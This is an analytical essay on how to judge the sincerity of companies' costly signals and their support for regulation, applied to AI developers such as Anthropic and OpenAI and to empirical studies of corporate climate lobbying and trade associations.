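One of the report's case studies compared AI companies. OpenAI published a system card describing GPT-4's risks, but the report judged that the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the card as a signal of the company's commitment to safety. The report viewed Anthropic more favorably because it had held back Claude until another company released a similar product. It classed this delay as an installment cost, presumably because Anthropic gave up revenue for as long as it waited.

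The delay is weaker evidence than the report suggests. Anthropic probably gave up money and attention, but a company might also delay a product because the product isn't ready or the company lacks the computing power to serve many users. Outsiders could see that Claude came out after ChatGPT, but they mostly had to take Anthropic's word for the reason.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her in an email, saying the paper put the company at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation, according to Futurism's summary of reporting by The New York Times. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a claim from The New Yorker that Altman then set directors against each other to force Toner off the board. Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors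 to do this. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment.

The board fired Altman that November, and he returned within days after employees protested. The paper was one source of tension between Altman and the board, according to media reports cited by Axios (2023). It probably wasn't the main reason for the firing. Toner said the issue was trust rather than AI safety (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

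If the account of Altman's email is right, OpenAI's leadership thought outside opinion of its safety practices mattered a great deal while regulators were investigating. A company in that position has more to gain from being believed, so it has to give up more before observers can rule out that it is acting for the credit.

### How tied hands can come loose

Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, first published in 2023, included a commitment to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. The commitment was unilateral, so it applied even if Anthropic's competitors carried on. This was a clear case of tied hands, because Anthropic gave up little by announcing the commitment but could expect critics, employees and customers to object if it backed out.

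In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that it did so because it would rather keep up with its rivals than delay a risky model on its own. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a developer that stops alone loses sales and influence while the world gets dangerous models at nearly the same time. But this was also true in 2023, and the commitment was only worth something because it was supposed to hold under that kind of pressure.

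Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said all the AI companies give in to their incentives, and Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety.

This criticism was the cost meant to hold Anthropic to its word, and it wasn't large enough. A promise works only while breaking it costs more than keeping it. Suppose breaking a pledge to pause would cost a company $200 million in goodwill. The company will keep the pledge if pausing would cost $50 million in lost sales, but not if competition raises that figure to $1 billion. A company can therefore make a promise sincerely and still break it later, so the reversal doesn't prove that Anthropic was bluffing in 2023, but it does give outsiders good reason to discount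 similar promises from Anthropic and from competitors under the same pressure.

Anthropic also wrote the policy itself and could amend it. A company that changes a promise before having to keep it avoids an obvious breach, which probably makes the reaction milder. A law is harder to escape, because the company can't repeal it alone. Anthropic made a similar argument in its letter supporting SB 53, but that bill doesn't require anyone to pause, so it didn't replace the commitment Anthropic dropped.

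At around the same time, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The refusal led to the supply-chain designation and to the Department of War cutting its use of Claude. Anthropic kept to one position at a real cost while giving up another. How informative the refusal is depends on what Anthropic expected. If it thought the department would back down, the refusal shows that it was willing to risk the loss, but not necessarily to accept it.

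### A checklist for judging costly acts

The aim is to work out whether a company that didn't hold the stated view would have done the same thing. The first four questions below help answer the last one.

1. **How large is the cost?** A sum that would ruin a small company may be trivial for Google. The useful comparison is with what the company could gain from being believed, and only costs that it expected when it acted should count.

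2. **Who pays?** If an executive donates personal money, this is evidence of what the executive wants, and only indirectly of what the company wants. Even when the company pays, the people who chose to spend the money may bear little of the cost themselves.

3. **Can the company undo it?** It can't get back money it has already spent on advertisements, but it can amend a policy or cancel funding that it has only announced. For a promise, it helps to ask who would notice a reversal and what they could do about it.

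4. **Can outsiders trace it to the company?** They can't learn what a company wants from an act they don't know is its own. But an act that a company tried to keep secret can be very good evidence if it comes out later, because the company wasn't expecting any credit. In the dollar example, the opportunist wouldn't run the campaign in secret even if it were free, since it would only be helping a bill it dislikes.

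5. **Would an insincere company have paid it too?** This means listing the other things the company could get from the act, such as publicity, recruits or a rule that burdens its rivals, and estimating whether they would have been worth the price on their own.

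## Support for regulation that also serves the company

The $20 million campaign in the earlier dollar example can show that a company wants a bill, but not why.

Suppose the sincere company in that example, which would gain $200 million, values the bill for its effect on safety. A second company doesn't care about safety, but would also gain $200 million, because the bill would cost its rivals more than itself. With the same $15 million gain from being believed and the same 5-point effect on the bill's chances, the most each would pay for the campaign is:

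Safety-minded company: $15m + (5% × $200m) = $25m

Competitive company: $15m + (5% × $200m) = $25m

Both companies will run the $20 million campaign. Willingness to spend more can show that a company wants the bill more, but these two want it equally, so they would make the same choice at any price.

### How a costly rule can be profitable

Economists call the competitive company's strategy raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive competitors out. Raising competitors' costs can pay immediately, even if they all stay, whereas predatory pricing pays off only if they leave. For example, a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing a company that already meets it almost nothing.

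Their model has one dominant company and many small ones. The dominant company profits if a rule raises the market price by more than its own average cost. If its output stays the same, the price rises by:

Price rise = M / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ))

M is the increase in the small companies' marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer. σ is the dominant company's market share, and ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers and small companies respond to prices. If M is $3 a month, σ is 0.5, ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 2, the price rises by $2. A dominant company whose average cost rises by 50 cents earns an extra $1.50 a month from each customer. But if customers would leave at the slightest price increase, ε is very large and the rule only adds to the dominant company's costs.

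While reviewing regulations for the US government in the 1970s, the economist Bruce Yandle noticed that some companies were afraid of losing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on principle, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down their competition. An AI developer can support regulation for both reasons at once, which makes its motives harder to work out than those of two separate groups.

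### Evidence from climate lobbying

Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, used this idea to explain why some companies lobby for climate rules that raise their own costs. In the basic model, two companies sell the same product and a rule adds to the cost of each unit. If the market price is 100 minus total output and the companies have no other costs, each one's profit is:

Profit = (100 − 2 × own added cost + rival's added cost)² / 9

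Without the rule, each company earns a profit of 1,111. If the rule adds 5 to Company A's costs and 20 to Company B's, A's profit rises to 1,344 and B's falls to 469. If it adds 5 to A's costs and only 8 to B's, A's profit falls to 1,067. A gains only when the rule adds more than twice as much to B's costs as to A's.

Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a state renewable energy standard in 2004. It then found that the standard was much harder on its competitors' older gas plants, and joined a campaign for a stricter one in 2007. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) offers a broader theory of how companies come to support rules over several rounds of policymaking. A company's earlier opposition doesn't prove that its current support is fake, but what changed in between may suggest its motive.

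Kennard tested the argument on a 2009 bill to cap US carbon emissions, using data on 8,216 publicly traded companies in 276 industries. Missing data reduced the two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 observations. Kennard counted a company as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill, and estimated the costs to a company's competitors from how many of them were in areas that relied heavily on coal power or had coal reserves.

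When competitors' expected costs were one standard deviation above average, a company was about 70 percent more likely to lobby for the bill. A base rate of 1 percent, for example, would rise to 1.7 percent. The company's own location had a small effect that was not statistically significant.

These are correlations, and Kennard measured where companies were rather than what their executives wanted. But a company's concern about the climate seems unlikely to depend on where its competitors are, so the study is fairly good evidence that competition influences lobbying.

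Kennard also compared manufacturers' share prices after the House passed the bill with what the wider market would have predicted. Share prices fell on average, but in many industries a minority of companies gained. Nitzberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* that Anthropic's shares rose on November 30, 2026, the day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared an essay calling for federal AI regulation. This is much weaker evidence that investors expected regulation to help Anthropic, because an essay doesn't enact regulation and the shares could have risen for many other reasons.

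### The regulatory capture charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In 2026 some lawmakers called the company's push for AI rules a disguised power grab (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*).

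Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that the term doesn't fit here, because big companies don't need to capture rules they wrote themselves. Whatever the name, the charge has four parts:

1. Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade governments to regulate it.
2. The rules would cost Anthropic's competitors more than they cost Anthropic.
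3. Anthropic would gain more from its competitors' losses than it spent on complying.
4. Anthropic supports the rules for that reason.

Anthropic warns about AI's risks and asks for regulation. Calling this fear-mongering assumes the warnings are exaggerated, and whether they are depends on how dangerous AI is, not on how Anthropic lobbies.

Whether regulation would cost competitors more than it costs Anthropic depends on the rule. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted practices similar to its own. If so, the bill would cost those companies little and give Anthropic little advantage over them. A requirement for government approval before release could cost some competitors more. Sacks warned in August 2026 that such a requirement would leave models waiting to be tested (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants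 a 'DMV for AI'*). A six-month wait would probably hurt a startup with one product more than it would hurt Anthropic.

Anthropic's main reply is that it supports exemptions for small companies. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. Anthropic's own revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year. In August 2026, Amodei added that the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and help smaller competitors.

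Kennard's analysis of foreign competitors, which escape domestic rules, suggests that exempting some competitors weakens a company's competitive motive to support regulation. If a rule binds all six companies in a market, one of them gains when its added cost is below five-sixths of its rivals' average added cost. If two of its rivals are exempt, its added cost has to be below half the average for the three rivals still bound. The model assumes that the companies sell the same product, so these fractions are only a rough guide to the AI industry.

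However, Amodei described the exemption too broadly, because SB 53's reporting rules also cover smaller developers of the most powerful models. Few startups can afford to train such models, but those that can are the most likely to compete with Anthropic.

Amodei also pointed out that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense. This gives Anthropic a good reason not to hurt startups that build products on Claude, but not a reason to protect those that build competing models. Lowe Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic can't afford for AI to stop being an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

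Even if a rule would help Anthropic against its rivals, that may not be why Anthropic supports it. A company worried about safety also wants less careful rivals to face higher costs, because otherwise they can undercut it. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for supporting SB 53.

In October 2026 safety advocates made almost the opposite complaint, after Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

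Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied in a post that the draft bill left out some things the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic also said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

A rule that rarely blocks anyone's models is a poor way to hurt competitors, so the draft is some evidence against Sacks's charge. But a company trying to limit its own costs would likely propose the same kind of rule. Anthropic circulated the draft privately, so it probably wasn't seeking public credit. That makes the draft better evidence than a public letter of what Anthropic would accept.

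### Liability limits and preemption

OpenAI supports limits on AI developers' legal liability. People readily believe that a company wants to pay less in court, so OpenAI doesn't need a costly signal to prove that it does. It may also believe that unlimited liability would keep useful products off the market, but a company that only wanted to save money would make the same argument.

The effect on rivals depends on who qualifies for the protection. If every developer gets the same protection, those with the most users probably gain the most, and OpenAI has more than a billion users. If developers have to pay for expensive audits to qualify, small ones may remain fully liable. A legislator could ask whether OpenAI would still support a version that protected only small developers.

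Preemption can help small companies, because working out how to comply with 50 state laws costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. But if Congress overrides state laws without replacing them, the companies those laws bind benefit most. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged California's governor not to pass rules that might drive AI startups out of the state, according to AI News. The letter didn't name the bill SB 53. If Lehane was referring to that bill, concern for startups is a weak explanation, since its heaviest requirements apply to large companies like OpenAI.

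Anthropic wants some preemption too. It says it prefers a national standard to a patchwork of state laws, and its draft bill would have overridden some of them. But in 2025 it opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Amodei said offered no federal alternative. If either company mainly wants consistency, it should support preemption by a federal rule at least as strict as the state laws it replaces.

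Companies can also want rules because rules make the government more predictable. In June 2026, executives at frontier AI companies told Politico that the Trump administration's improvised restrictions were worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). Such executives may want formal rules even if they care little about safety and expect no advantage over rivals.

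### Tests that partly separate the motives

One test of such support is whether the rule binds the company itself. Anthropic's support for SB 53 does better on this test than its support for chip export controls, which mainly restrict chipmakers. But a rule can bind every company and still favour those that already comply, so the costs it would add for each company are more informative than a list of the companies it covers.

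A company's position on exempting small firms is also evidence of why it supports a regulation. If complying costs any company $5 million a year, that is 0.07 percent of revenue for a company with $7 billion in revenue and 10 percent for one with $50 million. A large company that wanted to burden small rivals would oppose exempting them. Supporting the exemption doesn't rule out a wish to burden larger rivals, though, and a company may support it partly to avoid criticism. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

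The most informative test is whether support survives an amendment that removes the advantage. The table applies two amendments to the dollar example.

| Version of the bill | Most the safety-minded company would pay | Most the competitive company would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $25m | $25m |
| The state covers rivals' compliance costs | $25m | $15m |
| Costly paperwork replaces the safety rules | $15m | $25m |

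If a campaign costs $20 million, only the safety-minded company campaigns for the bill with state funding, and only the competitive company campaigns for the bill with extra paperwork. A company with mixed motives that gains $100 million from safety and $100 million from its rivals' losses would pay up to $20 million to campaign for either bill.

Real amendments rarely isolate one motive. In 2024 Anthropic gave qualified support to SB 1047, an earlier California bill, after revisions it had helped influence, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Amodei later said the bill's testing requirements had seemed too rigid. If the revisions made compliance easier for everyone, they are slight evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to burden its rivals. But a company trying to reduce its own costs would request the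 same changes.

### When the motive matters

A legislator who has good independent evidence about a bill may not need to know why a company supports it. The company's campaign helps the bill either way, and a rule can be worthwhile even if it favours big companies. Kahn compares AI regulation with food safety rules, which restaurant chains probably find easier to follow than small restaurants do. But the public is better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

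A company's motive matters more when the legislator relies on it for facts. In the earlier cheap talk example, a company that secretly wanted a stricter rule than the evidence justified got one by saying "serious" too often. A company that hopes to burden its rivals also has a reason to understate what a rule would cost them, so a legislator should ask small developers for their own estimates.

Motive also helps predict how long support will last. Kennard found that reducing costs for less prepared companies can lead to weaker regulation, because better prepared companies then have less reason to lobby for it. A legislator who amends a bill to help small developers may therefore lose a large company's support.

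## Studies comparing what companies say with how they lobby

The most direct way to test a company's stated position is to compare it with the company's lobbying. If a company says it supports a bill while its lobbyists ask legislators to kill it, researchers can discount the statement without estimating what it cost the company. This comparison is hard in the United States because companies have to disclose that they lobbied on a bill, but usually not which side they took. Researchers have found several ways around the problem, mostly by studying climate policy, where many companies have made public promises.

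### What lobbying disclosures leave out

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that lobby the federal government must file regular reports (quarterly since 2008). Each report lists the issues the lobbyists worked on, the parts of government they contacted and the total spent. The company doesn't have to say whether it wanted a bill to pass.

In the May 2026 version of *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, Leippold, Sautner and Yu used the language model GPT-4 to infer from the wording of climate-related reports whether each company supported or opposed climate policy. GPT-4 couldn't classify more than 76 percent of the reports. It classed about 20 percent as supporting climate policy and 4 percent as opposing it. Companies are probably more willing to write down a popular position than an unpopular one, so this five-to-one ratio doesn't show how many companies are on each side.

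The spending figures are also imprecise. The average report covers 2.4 issues but gives only one total, so Leippold and colleagues divide that total equally among the issues. If a company spends $300,000 lobbying on AI, taxes and immigration, this method assigns $100,000 to AI, though the real figure could be $10,000 or $290,000.

Donations are easier to trace because political committees must report the contributions they receive, and the records are public. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, many companies promised to stop donating to members of Congress who had voted against certifying the presidential election. Anyone can check such a promise against the records of the company's PAC. But a company could keep its promise while paying dues to a trade association whose PAC supported the same politicians.

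A company's PAC donations also reveal little about its position on a bill, because most PACs give to both parties. Leippold and colleagues studied 1,384 listed companies and 1,053 trade associations that both lobbied and donated, and found that fewer than 20 percent gave mainly to one party.

### Five states that make lobbyists declare a side

Colorado, Iowa, Nebraska, New Jersey and Wisconsin require organisations that lobby on a bill to disclose their position on it. *Walking the CSR Talk in Politics*, by He, Henisz and colleagues, used these disclosures to compare companies' lobbying with their rhetoric. (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility.) The paper covers 388,083 declarations on 33,890 bills from 2015 to 2020, counting an organisation's repeated lobbying against the same bill in a year as one declaration. The declarations came from every kind of organisation that lobbied,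 but the main analysis covers 238 large companies.

He and colleagues used language-processing software to sort the bills by topic, which gave them 2,739 environmental bills and 17,273 social ones. They also had to work out what each bill would do, since bills on the same topic can have opposite aims. One Nebraska bill would have required some public power districts to generate renewable energy, while another would have put a moratorium on industrial wind projects. The researchers inferred a bill's direction from the politics of its sponsors. A company counted as supporting an environmental cause if it supported a liberal-leaning environmental bill or opposed a conservative-leaning one.

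One study measured rhetoric by counting environmental and social words in companies' annual reports, as a share of all words on a range of business topics. It then tested whether a company lobbied more for environmental causes in years when it talked more about the environment.

Environmental rhetoric had no statistically significant relationship with either support or opposition. More rhetoric about social issues wasn't associated with more support for social causes either. When the researchers counted "undecided" as mild opposition to a bill, more of this rhetoric was associated with fewer declarations of support for social causes (p = 0.023) and, less certainly, with more declarations of opposition (p = 0.099).

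How a study treats "undecided" matters because it is the most common answer. On bills about carbon emissions, companies declared support 67 times, opposition 72 times and "undecided" 399 times. They avoided taking a side about three-quarters of the time, even though the law required them to declare a position. Professional lobbyists told the researchers that "undecided" most likely means soft opposition, such as raising concerns about part of a bill or trying to slow it down. This is plausible, since a company with no opinion has little reason to pay someone to discuss the bill. But a company might also choose "undecided" because it likes a bill and wants one small change.

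Lobbying matched rhetoric better at companies whose boards oversaw their political activities. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 6 for policies such as having a board committee review payments to trade associations. In 2020, 87 of the 238 companies had such a committee, up from 70 in 2015. At companies with higher scores, environmental rhetoric was more strongly associated with support for environmental causes. The same was true of social rhetoric, but only when the researchers counted "undecided" as opposition.

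The oversight may not have caused the consistency. Managers who already want the company to be consistent may also be more willing to accept oversight, and activist shareholders could push for both. Some of the findings may also be due to chance. The paper's main results include 56 coefficients on rhetoric, oversight, the mix of industries that board members come from, and combinations of these. Nine are significant at the 5 percent level, compared with the three or so we would expect if none of the relationships were real. The oversight result for social issues is the least likely to be due to chance, with p-values of less than 0.001 for support and 0.008 for opposition.

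A bigger problem is that word counts measure attention rather than approval. A company that warns shareholders about the cost of carbon rules uses many of the same words as one that promises to cut its emissions. The study is a good reason not to treat environmental talk as a sign of environmental lobbying, but it doesn't show that companies broke their promises. By August 2025, the *Strategic Management Journal* had asked for a revised version, according to Tony He's CV, which lists the paper under a new title.

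### Inferring the side from executives' donations

At the federal level, Leippold and colleagues infer a company's side on climate policy from its executives' personal donations. They count the company's climate lobbying as anti-climate if the executives gave at least 75 percent of their political donations over three years to Republicans, and as pro-climate if they gave that share to Democrats. When the executives' donations are inconclusive, the researchers use those of the company's lobbyists. By this measure, companies that lobbied on climate between 2001 and 2025 spent an average of $267,000 a year against climate policy and $195,000 a year for it.

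Political donations give some indication of how a company lobbies on the environment because the two parties vote very differently on it. On a scale from 0 to 1 that tracks environmental votes in Congress, the average Democratic score is always above 0.8, and nearly all Republican scores are below 0.2. The donation measure also agrees reasonably well with independent assessments of companies' positions. But an executive may donate to Republicans because of taxes while the company lobbies for solar subsidies, so the measure works better for averages across thousands of reports than for showing that one company contradicted itself.

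Leippold and colleagues did find that companies that spent a larger share of their earnings calls discussing green innovation also did more pro-climate lobbying relative to their size. When that share was one standard deviation higher, pro-climate lobbying was higher by 158 percent of its average.

This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the five-state study, because the two studies make different comparisons. He and colleagues compared each company with itself in other years, while Leippold and colleagues compared companies in the same industry. A company that makes electric vehicles may talk about them and lobby for them every year, even if it doesn't lobby more in the years when it talks more. Claims about products are also less like cheap talk than claims about values, because investors can later see whether the products appeared.

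### Camouflaged lobbying

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Leippold and colleagues describe a trend they call camouflaging. Before 2010, more than 80 percent of climate-related lobbying reports included a phrase such as "greenhouse gas" or "renewable energy". By the end of 2022, fewer than 35 percent did. The others mentioned only a bill, sometimes just by its number, so a reader would have to know, for example, that H.R.5376 was the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidised clean energy.

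FedEx is their main example. In 2009 it spent $5.3 million on what the researchers class as anti-climate lobbying, and they could identify 58 percent of it from keywords. In 2022 it spent $1.3 million, and they could identify only 4 percent from keywords.

Companies that had recently started lobbying against climate policy were especially likely to leave out the keywords. The share of their lobbying that researchers could identify only from bill names or codes was about 15 percentage points higher. Leippold and colleagues suggest that companies may be trying to influence policy without risking their public image.

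Companies may have more innocent reasons for listing a bill code instead of a phrase like "climate issues". A code is more precise, and anyone can look it up. The Inflation Reduction Act also covered other subjects, including the prices Medicare pays for drugs, so a drug company that lobbied on those prices could list the bill's code and be counted as a camouflaged climate lobbyist. This may be why pharmaceutical companies rank among the biggest pro-climate lobbyists in the study.

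HKU Business School's *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, a summary of the research, overstates the findings on camouflage and trade associations when it says they reveal a disconnect between what companies say about climate change and how they lobby. Camouflage makes lobbying harder to find, but a company can leave out the word "climate" whichever side it is on.

### Climate pledges and the lobbying behind them

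InfluenceMap, a London nonprofit, collects what companies say about climate policy on their websites, in calls with investors and in responses to government consultations, and grades how well these statements fit the goals of the Paris Agreement. A company's grade also takes into account the industry associations it belongs to. According to InfluenceMap's *Responsible Climate Lobbying*, its database covers more than 1,000 companies and 330 industry associations.

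In 2023 InfluenceMap assessed 293 of the world's largest companies. It judged that 58 percent of those with a net-zero or similar target were at risk of "net zero greenwash", meaning that their lobbying didn't match their targets, according to Trellis' *More than half of companies risk ‘net zero greenwash’, report says*. Of all 293 companies, it rated about a fifth "misaligned" with the Paris Agreement, 62 percent mixed and only 15 companies aligned. Microsoft was in the mixed group, with a B minus.

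InfluenceMap also counted how many of each company's web pages used the term "net zero" and found only a very weak positive correlation with good lobbying. Emerson Electric and Lowe's each had more than 2,000 such pages but got a D for lobbying, while General Mills and PayPal each had fewer than 20 and got a B. This result fits the five-state study. The page count is a slightly better test of sincerity because "net zero" is usually a goal a company endorses rather than a cost it warns about.

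The 58 percent figure is a share of the companies with targets, not of all 293, and "at risk of" is weaker than an accusation of lying. InfluenceMap also campaigns for climate policy and chose the standard it grades against. A company that sincerely wants to cut emissions but thinks a particular rule is badly designed could get a lower score for saying so.

The results also depend on how far a company is held responsible for its trade associations. Disney got a D although it had "very limited direct engagement with climate policy", according to InfluenceMap's Will Aitchison. It belonged to the US Chamber of Commerce and the California Chamber of Commerce, which both opposed climate policies, and one of its senior vice presidents sat on the California chamber's board. The board seat is reasonable evidence that Disney could have influenced the California chamber. Disney's membership of the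 US Chamber is weaker evidence, because it may have joined for other reasons.

Some of the inconsistency may come from poor coordination rather than deceit. Anne Kelly of Ceres, a nonprofit that works with companies and investors on sustainability, told Trellis that many companies may not know that their sustainability teams and lobbyists want different things. He et al. give a similar explanation. A statement from a poorly coordinated company can be sincere and still give a legislator little information about what its lobbyists will do.

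### How much of an association's lobbying belongs to each member

Leippold and colleagues tried to quantify each member's responsibility for an association's climate lobbying by dividing the lobbying among members in proportion to their revenue. Suppose an association spends $10 million fighting a bill, and a company that supports the bill has 30 percent of the members' combined revenue. The method would attribute $3 million of the spending against the bill to that company.

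The totals are also uncertain. In the December 2024 version of the paper, anti-climate lobbying through associations came to about 32 percent of what companies spent directly, compared with about 13 percent in the May 2026 version. The newer version covers more years, but a difference this large suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions.

It isn't clear whether investors hold companies responsible for association lobbying either. Since 2010, companies that did more anti-climate lobbying have had higher share returns, which Leippold and colleagues interpret as compensation for the risk that stricter climate policy would hurt them. In the newer version of their paper, including association lobbying weakens this relationship slightly, from 0.25 to 0.19 percent a month. They suggest this may be because association lobbying is harder to attribute to individual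 companies. But in the older version, including it made the relationship slightly stronger.

### Associations as cover

If outsiders can't attribute an association's lobbying to its members, a company has a reason to use associations to lobby for positions that would embarrass it. *Collective irresponsibility* (Toenshoff 2026, *Business and Politics*) tests whether companies do this.

Toenshoff begins with two German companies that lobbied differently in 2020, when the European Union was debating stricter limits on car exhaust. Volkswagen, which had a history of undermining emission rules, didn't want to invest in cleaner combustion engines. It lobbied through the European and German carmakers' associations and said nothing in public. Bosch, which makes car parts, also complained about the cost of stricter standards, but it responded to consultations under its own name and met policymakers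 directly.

Volkswagen had more than twice as many lobbyists in Brussels as Bosch, but it had more to fear from an unpopular position because it sells cars to the public and has outside shareholders. Bosch belongs to a foundation and the Bosch family, and its car parts business doesn't sell directly to consumers.

A year later the EU consulted on phasing out combustion engines. Volkswagen now had ambitious plans for electric cars and lobbied under its own name for strict carbon dioxide targets, while powerful carmakers' associations lobbied against the phase-out. So Volkswagen relied on its associations to speak for it only when its position was unpopular.

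Toenshoff then looked for the same pattern in InfluenceMap's scores for about 450 companies. Around 38 percent were consumer-facing, meaning they sold goods to people who knew whose product they were buying and could switch to a competitor. Companies' own lobbying tended to be greener than their associations'. On InfluenceMap's scale from 0 to 100, this gap was about 7 points larger for consumer-facing companies than for others, and about 5 points larger when Toenshoff compared companies in the same sector.

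When a company and its associations both took positions on the same topic, such as carbon taxes, consumer-facing companies took the greener position in 72 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for other companies. Consumer-facing companies were also more selective about when to keep quiet. The table shows the estimated share of cases in which a company said nothing while an association lobbied, by the association's position on a scale from −2 (clearly opposed to climate policy) to 2 (clearly in favour).

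| Association's position | Consumer-facing companies that kept quiet | Other companies that kept quiet |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 33.5% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 10.5% |

These are correlations, and InfluenceMap can only score lobbying that becomes public. The data also don't show whether a company and its association were talking about the same bill, or even the same country.

Fossil fuel companies may be another reason why associations are less green than their members. Meager (2024), in *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate*, reports that influential fossil fuel companies, whose survival climate policy could threaten, pull associations towards a "lowest common denominator". If so, a greener member may simply have failed to persuade its association.

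Both explanations are probably true of some companies. Being outvoted explains why a company's position differs from its association's, but it doesn't explain the company's silence very well. A consumer-facing company would have good reason to say it had been outvoted, because its customers would approve. Yet consumer-facing companies were more likely than others to keep quiet when their associations opposed climate policy.

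Even so, silence is weak evidence about any one company. Companies that weren't consumer-facing also kept quiet 26 percent of the time when associations took a hostile position. If they are a fair comparison, most of the silence among consumer-facing companies had nothing to do with consumers. Some companies probably didn't care enough about the topic to take a position.

### Do customers punish companies for lobbying?

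It only makes sense for a company to hide its lobbying behind an association if customers would react to the company's own lobbying but not to the association's. Toenshoff tested whether customers react this way in a survey of 992 people in Germany, 895 in the Netherlands, 882 in France and 869 in Italy.

All participants read about air travel, its emissions and policies to reduce them. Most also read about lobbying by one or more of three organisations: an airline that opposed climate policy, an airline that supported it, and an airline association that opposed it. Everyone then imagined booking a holiday and chose between flights on the two airlines. The flights cost the same in one choice, and the greener airline cost €4, €8 or €30 more in three others. The table compares each group with people who read nothing about lobbying.

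| What participants read | Change in the chance of choosing the greener airline |
|---|---|
| One airline lobbied against climate policy | +28 percentage points |
| One airline lobbied for it | +28 |
| Both of the above | +38 |
| The association lobbied against it | No significant change |
| The association and one airline lobbied against it | About +21 |
| The association lobbied against it and one airline for it | +30 |
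| All three lobbied | +36 |

When participants read only about the association, they had no way to tell the airlines apart. They blamed the industry to some extent, rating both airlines' flights as less attractive. But they were no more likely to take the train instead and no more willing to fly less in future, even if they worried a lot about climate change.

The effects on the choice of airline are large, but probably larger than in real life, because the choices were imaginary and people made them just after reading about the lobbying. Most real customers never hear about it. These same conditions make the result for associations more convincing. If people don't react to an association's lobbying when they have just read about it and have no money at stake, they are unlikely to react when buying a real ticket.

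A trade association protects its members less well from losing customers when one company publicly dissents. In the survey, when only the association lobbied against climate policy, the airline that opposed the policy lost no customers to its greener rival. When the rival also lobbied for the policy, the chance that customers would choose it rose by 30 percentage points, almost as much as when the other airline openly opposed the policy too. But the survey had only two airlines, so customers who wanted to reward one had to leave the other. In an industry with ten companies, nine could stay silent and the lost business would be spread among them.

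Companies seem to worry about a public backlash. Lobbyists and corporate representatives told Toenshoff they were very concerned about it, and one association representative described member companies as "terrified" of how consumers and investors would react.

Exposing companies' unpopular lobbying may also lead them to lobby through industry associations instead of stopping. SDG Action's *Net-zero saboteurs* reports that about half the companies in one assessment had significantly improved their scores on climate lobbying, partly because they were embarrassed when their direct lobbying was exposed. It also describes industry associations as a less visible way to lobby that remains open to companies. If a company stops opposing climate policy under its own name, its lobbying record would look much the same whether it had changed its mind or was relying on its association to continue the opposition.

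### Why outsiders can't verify arguments inside an association

A company's claim that it is working to change its association from within is cheap talk, even if the internal argument took months of staff time. Toenshoff points out that arguing internally therefore does little for a company's reputation.

This gives companies an incentive to put effort into public letters even when it would do more good inside the association. Suppose an association has two members, which want positions of 8 and 2 on the earlier scale, where 10 means "pass it as written". If each puts two units of effort into internal meetings, the association ends up at 5. If the member that wants 8 moves one unit from internal meetings to public letters, the association falls to 4. That member looks better, but the association lobbies harder against the bill. The letters may still be worth it if they persuade more legislators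 than the association does, but the company benefits either way.

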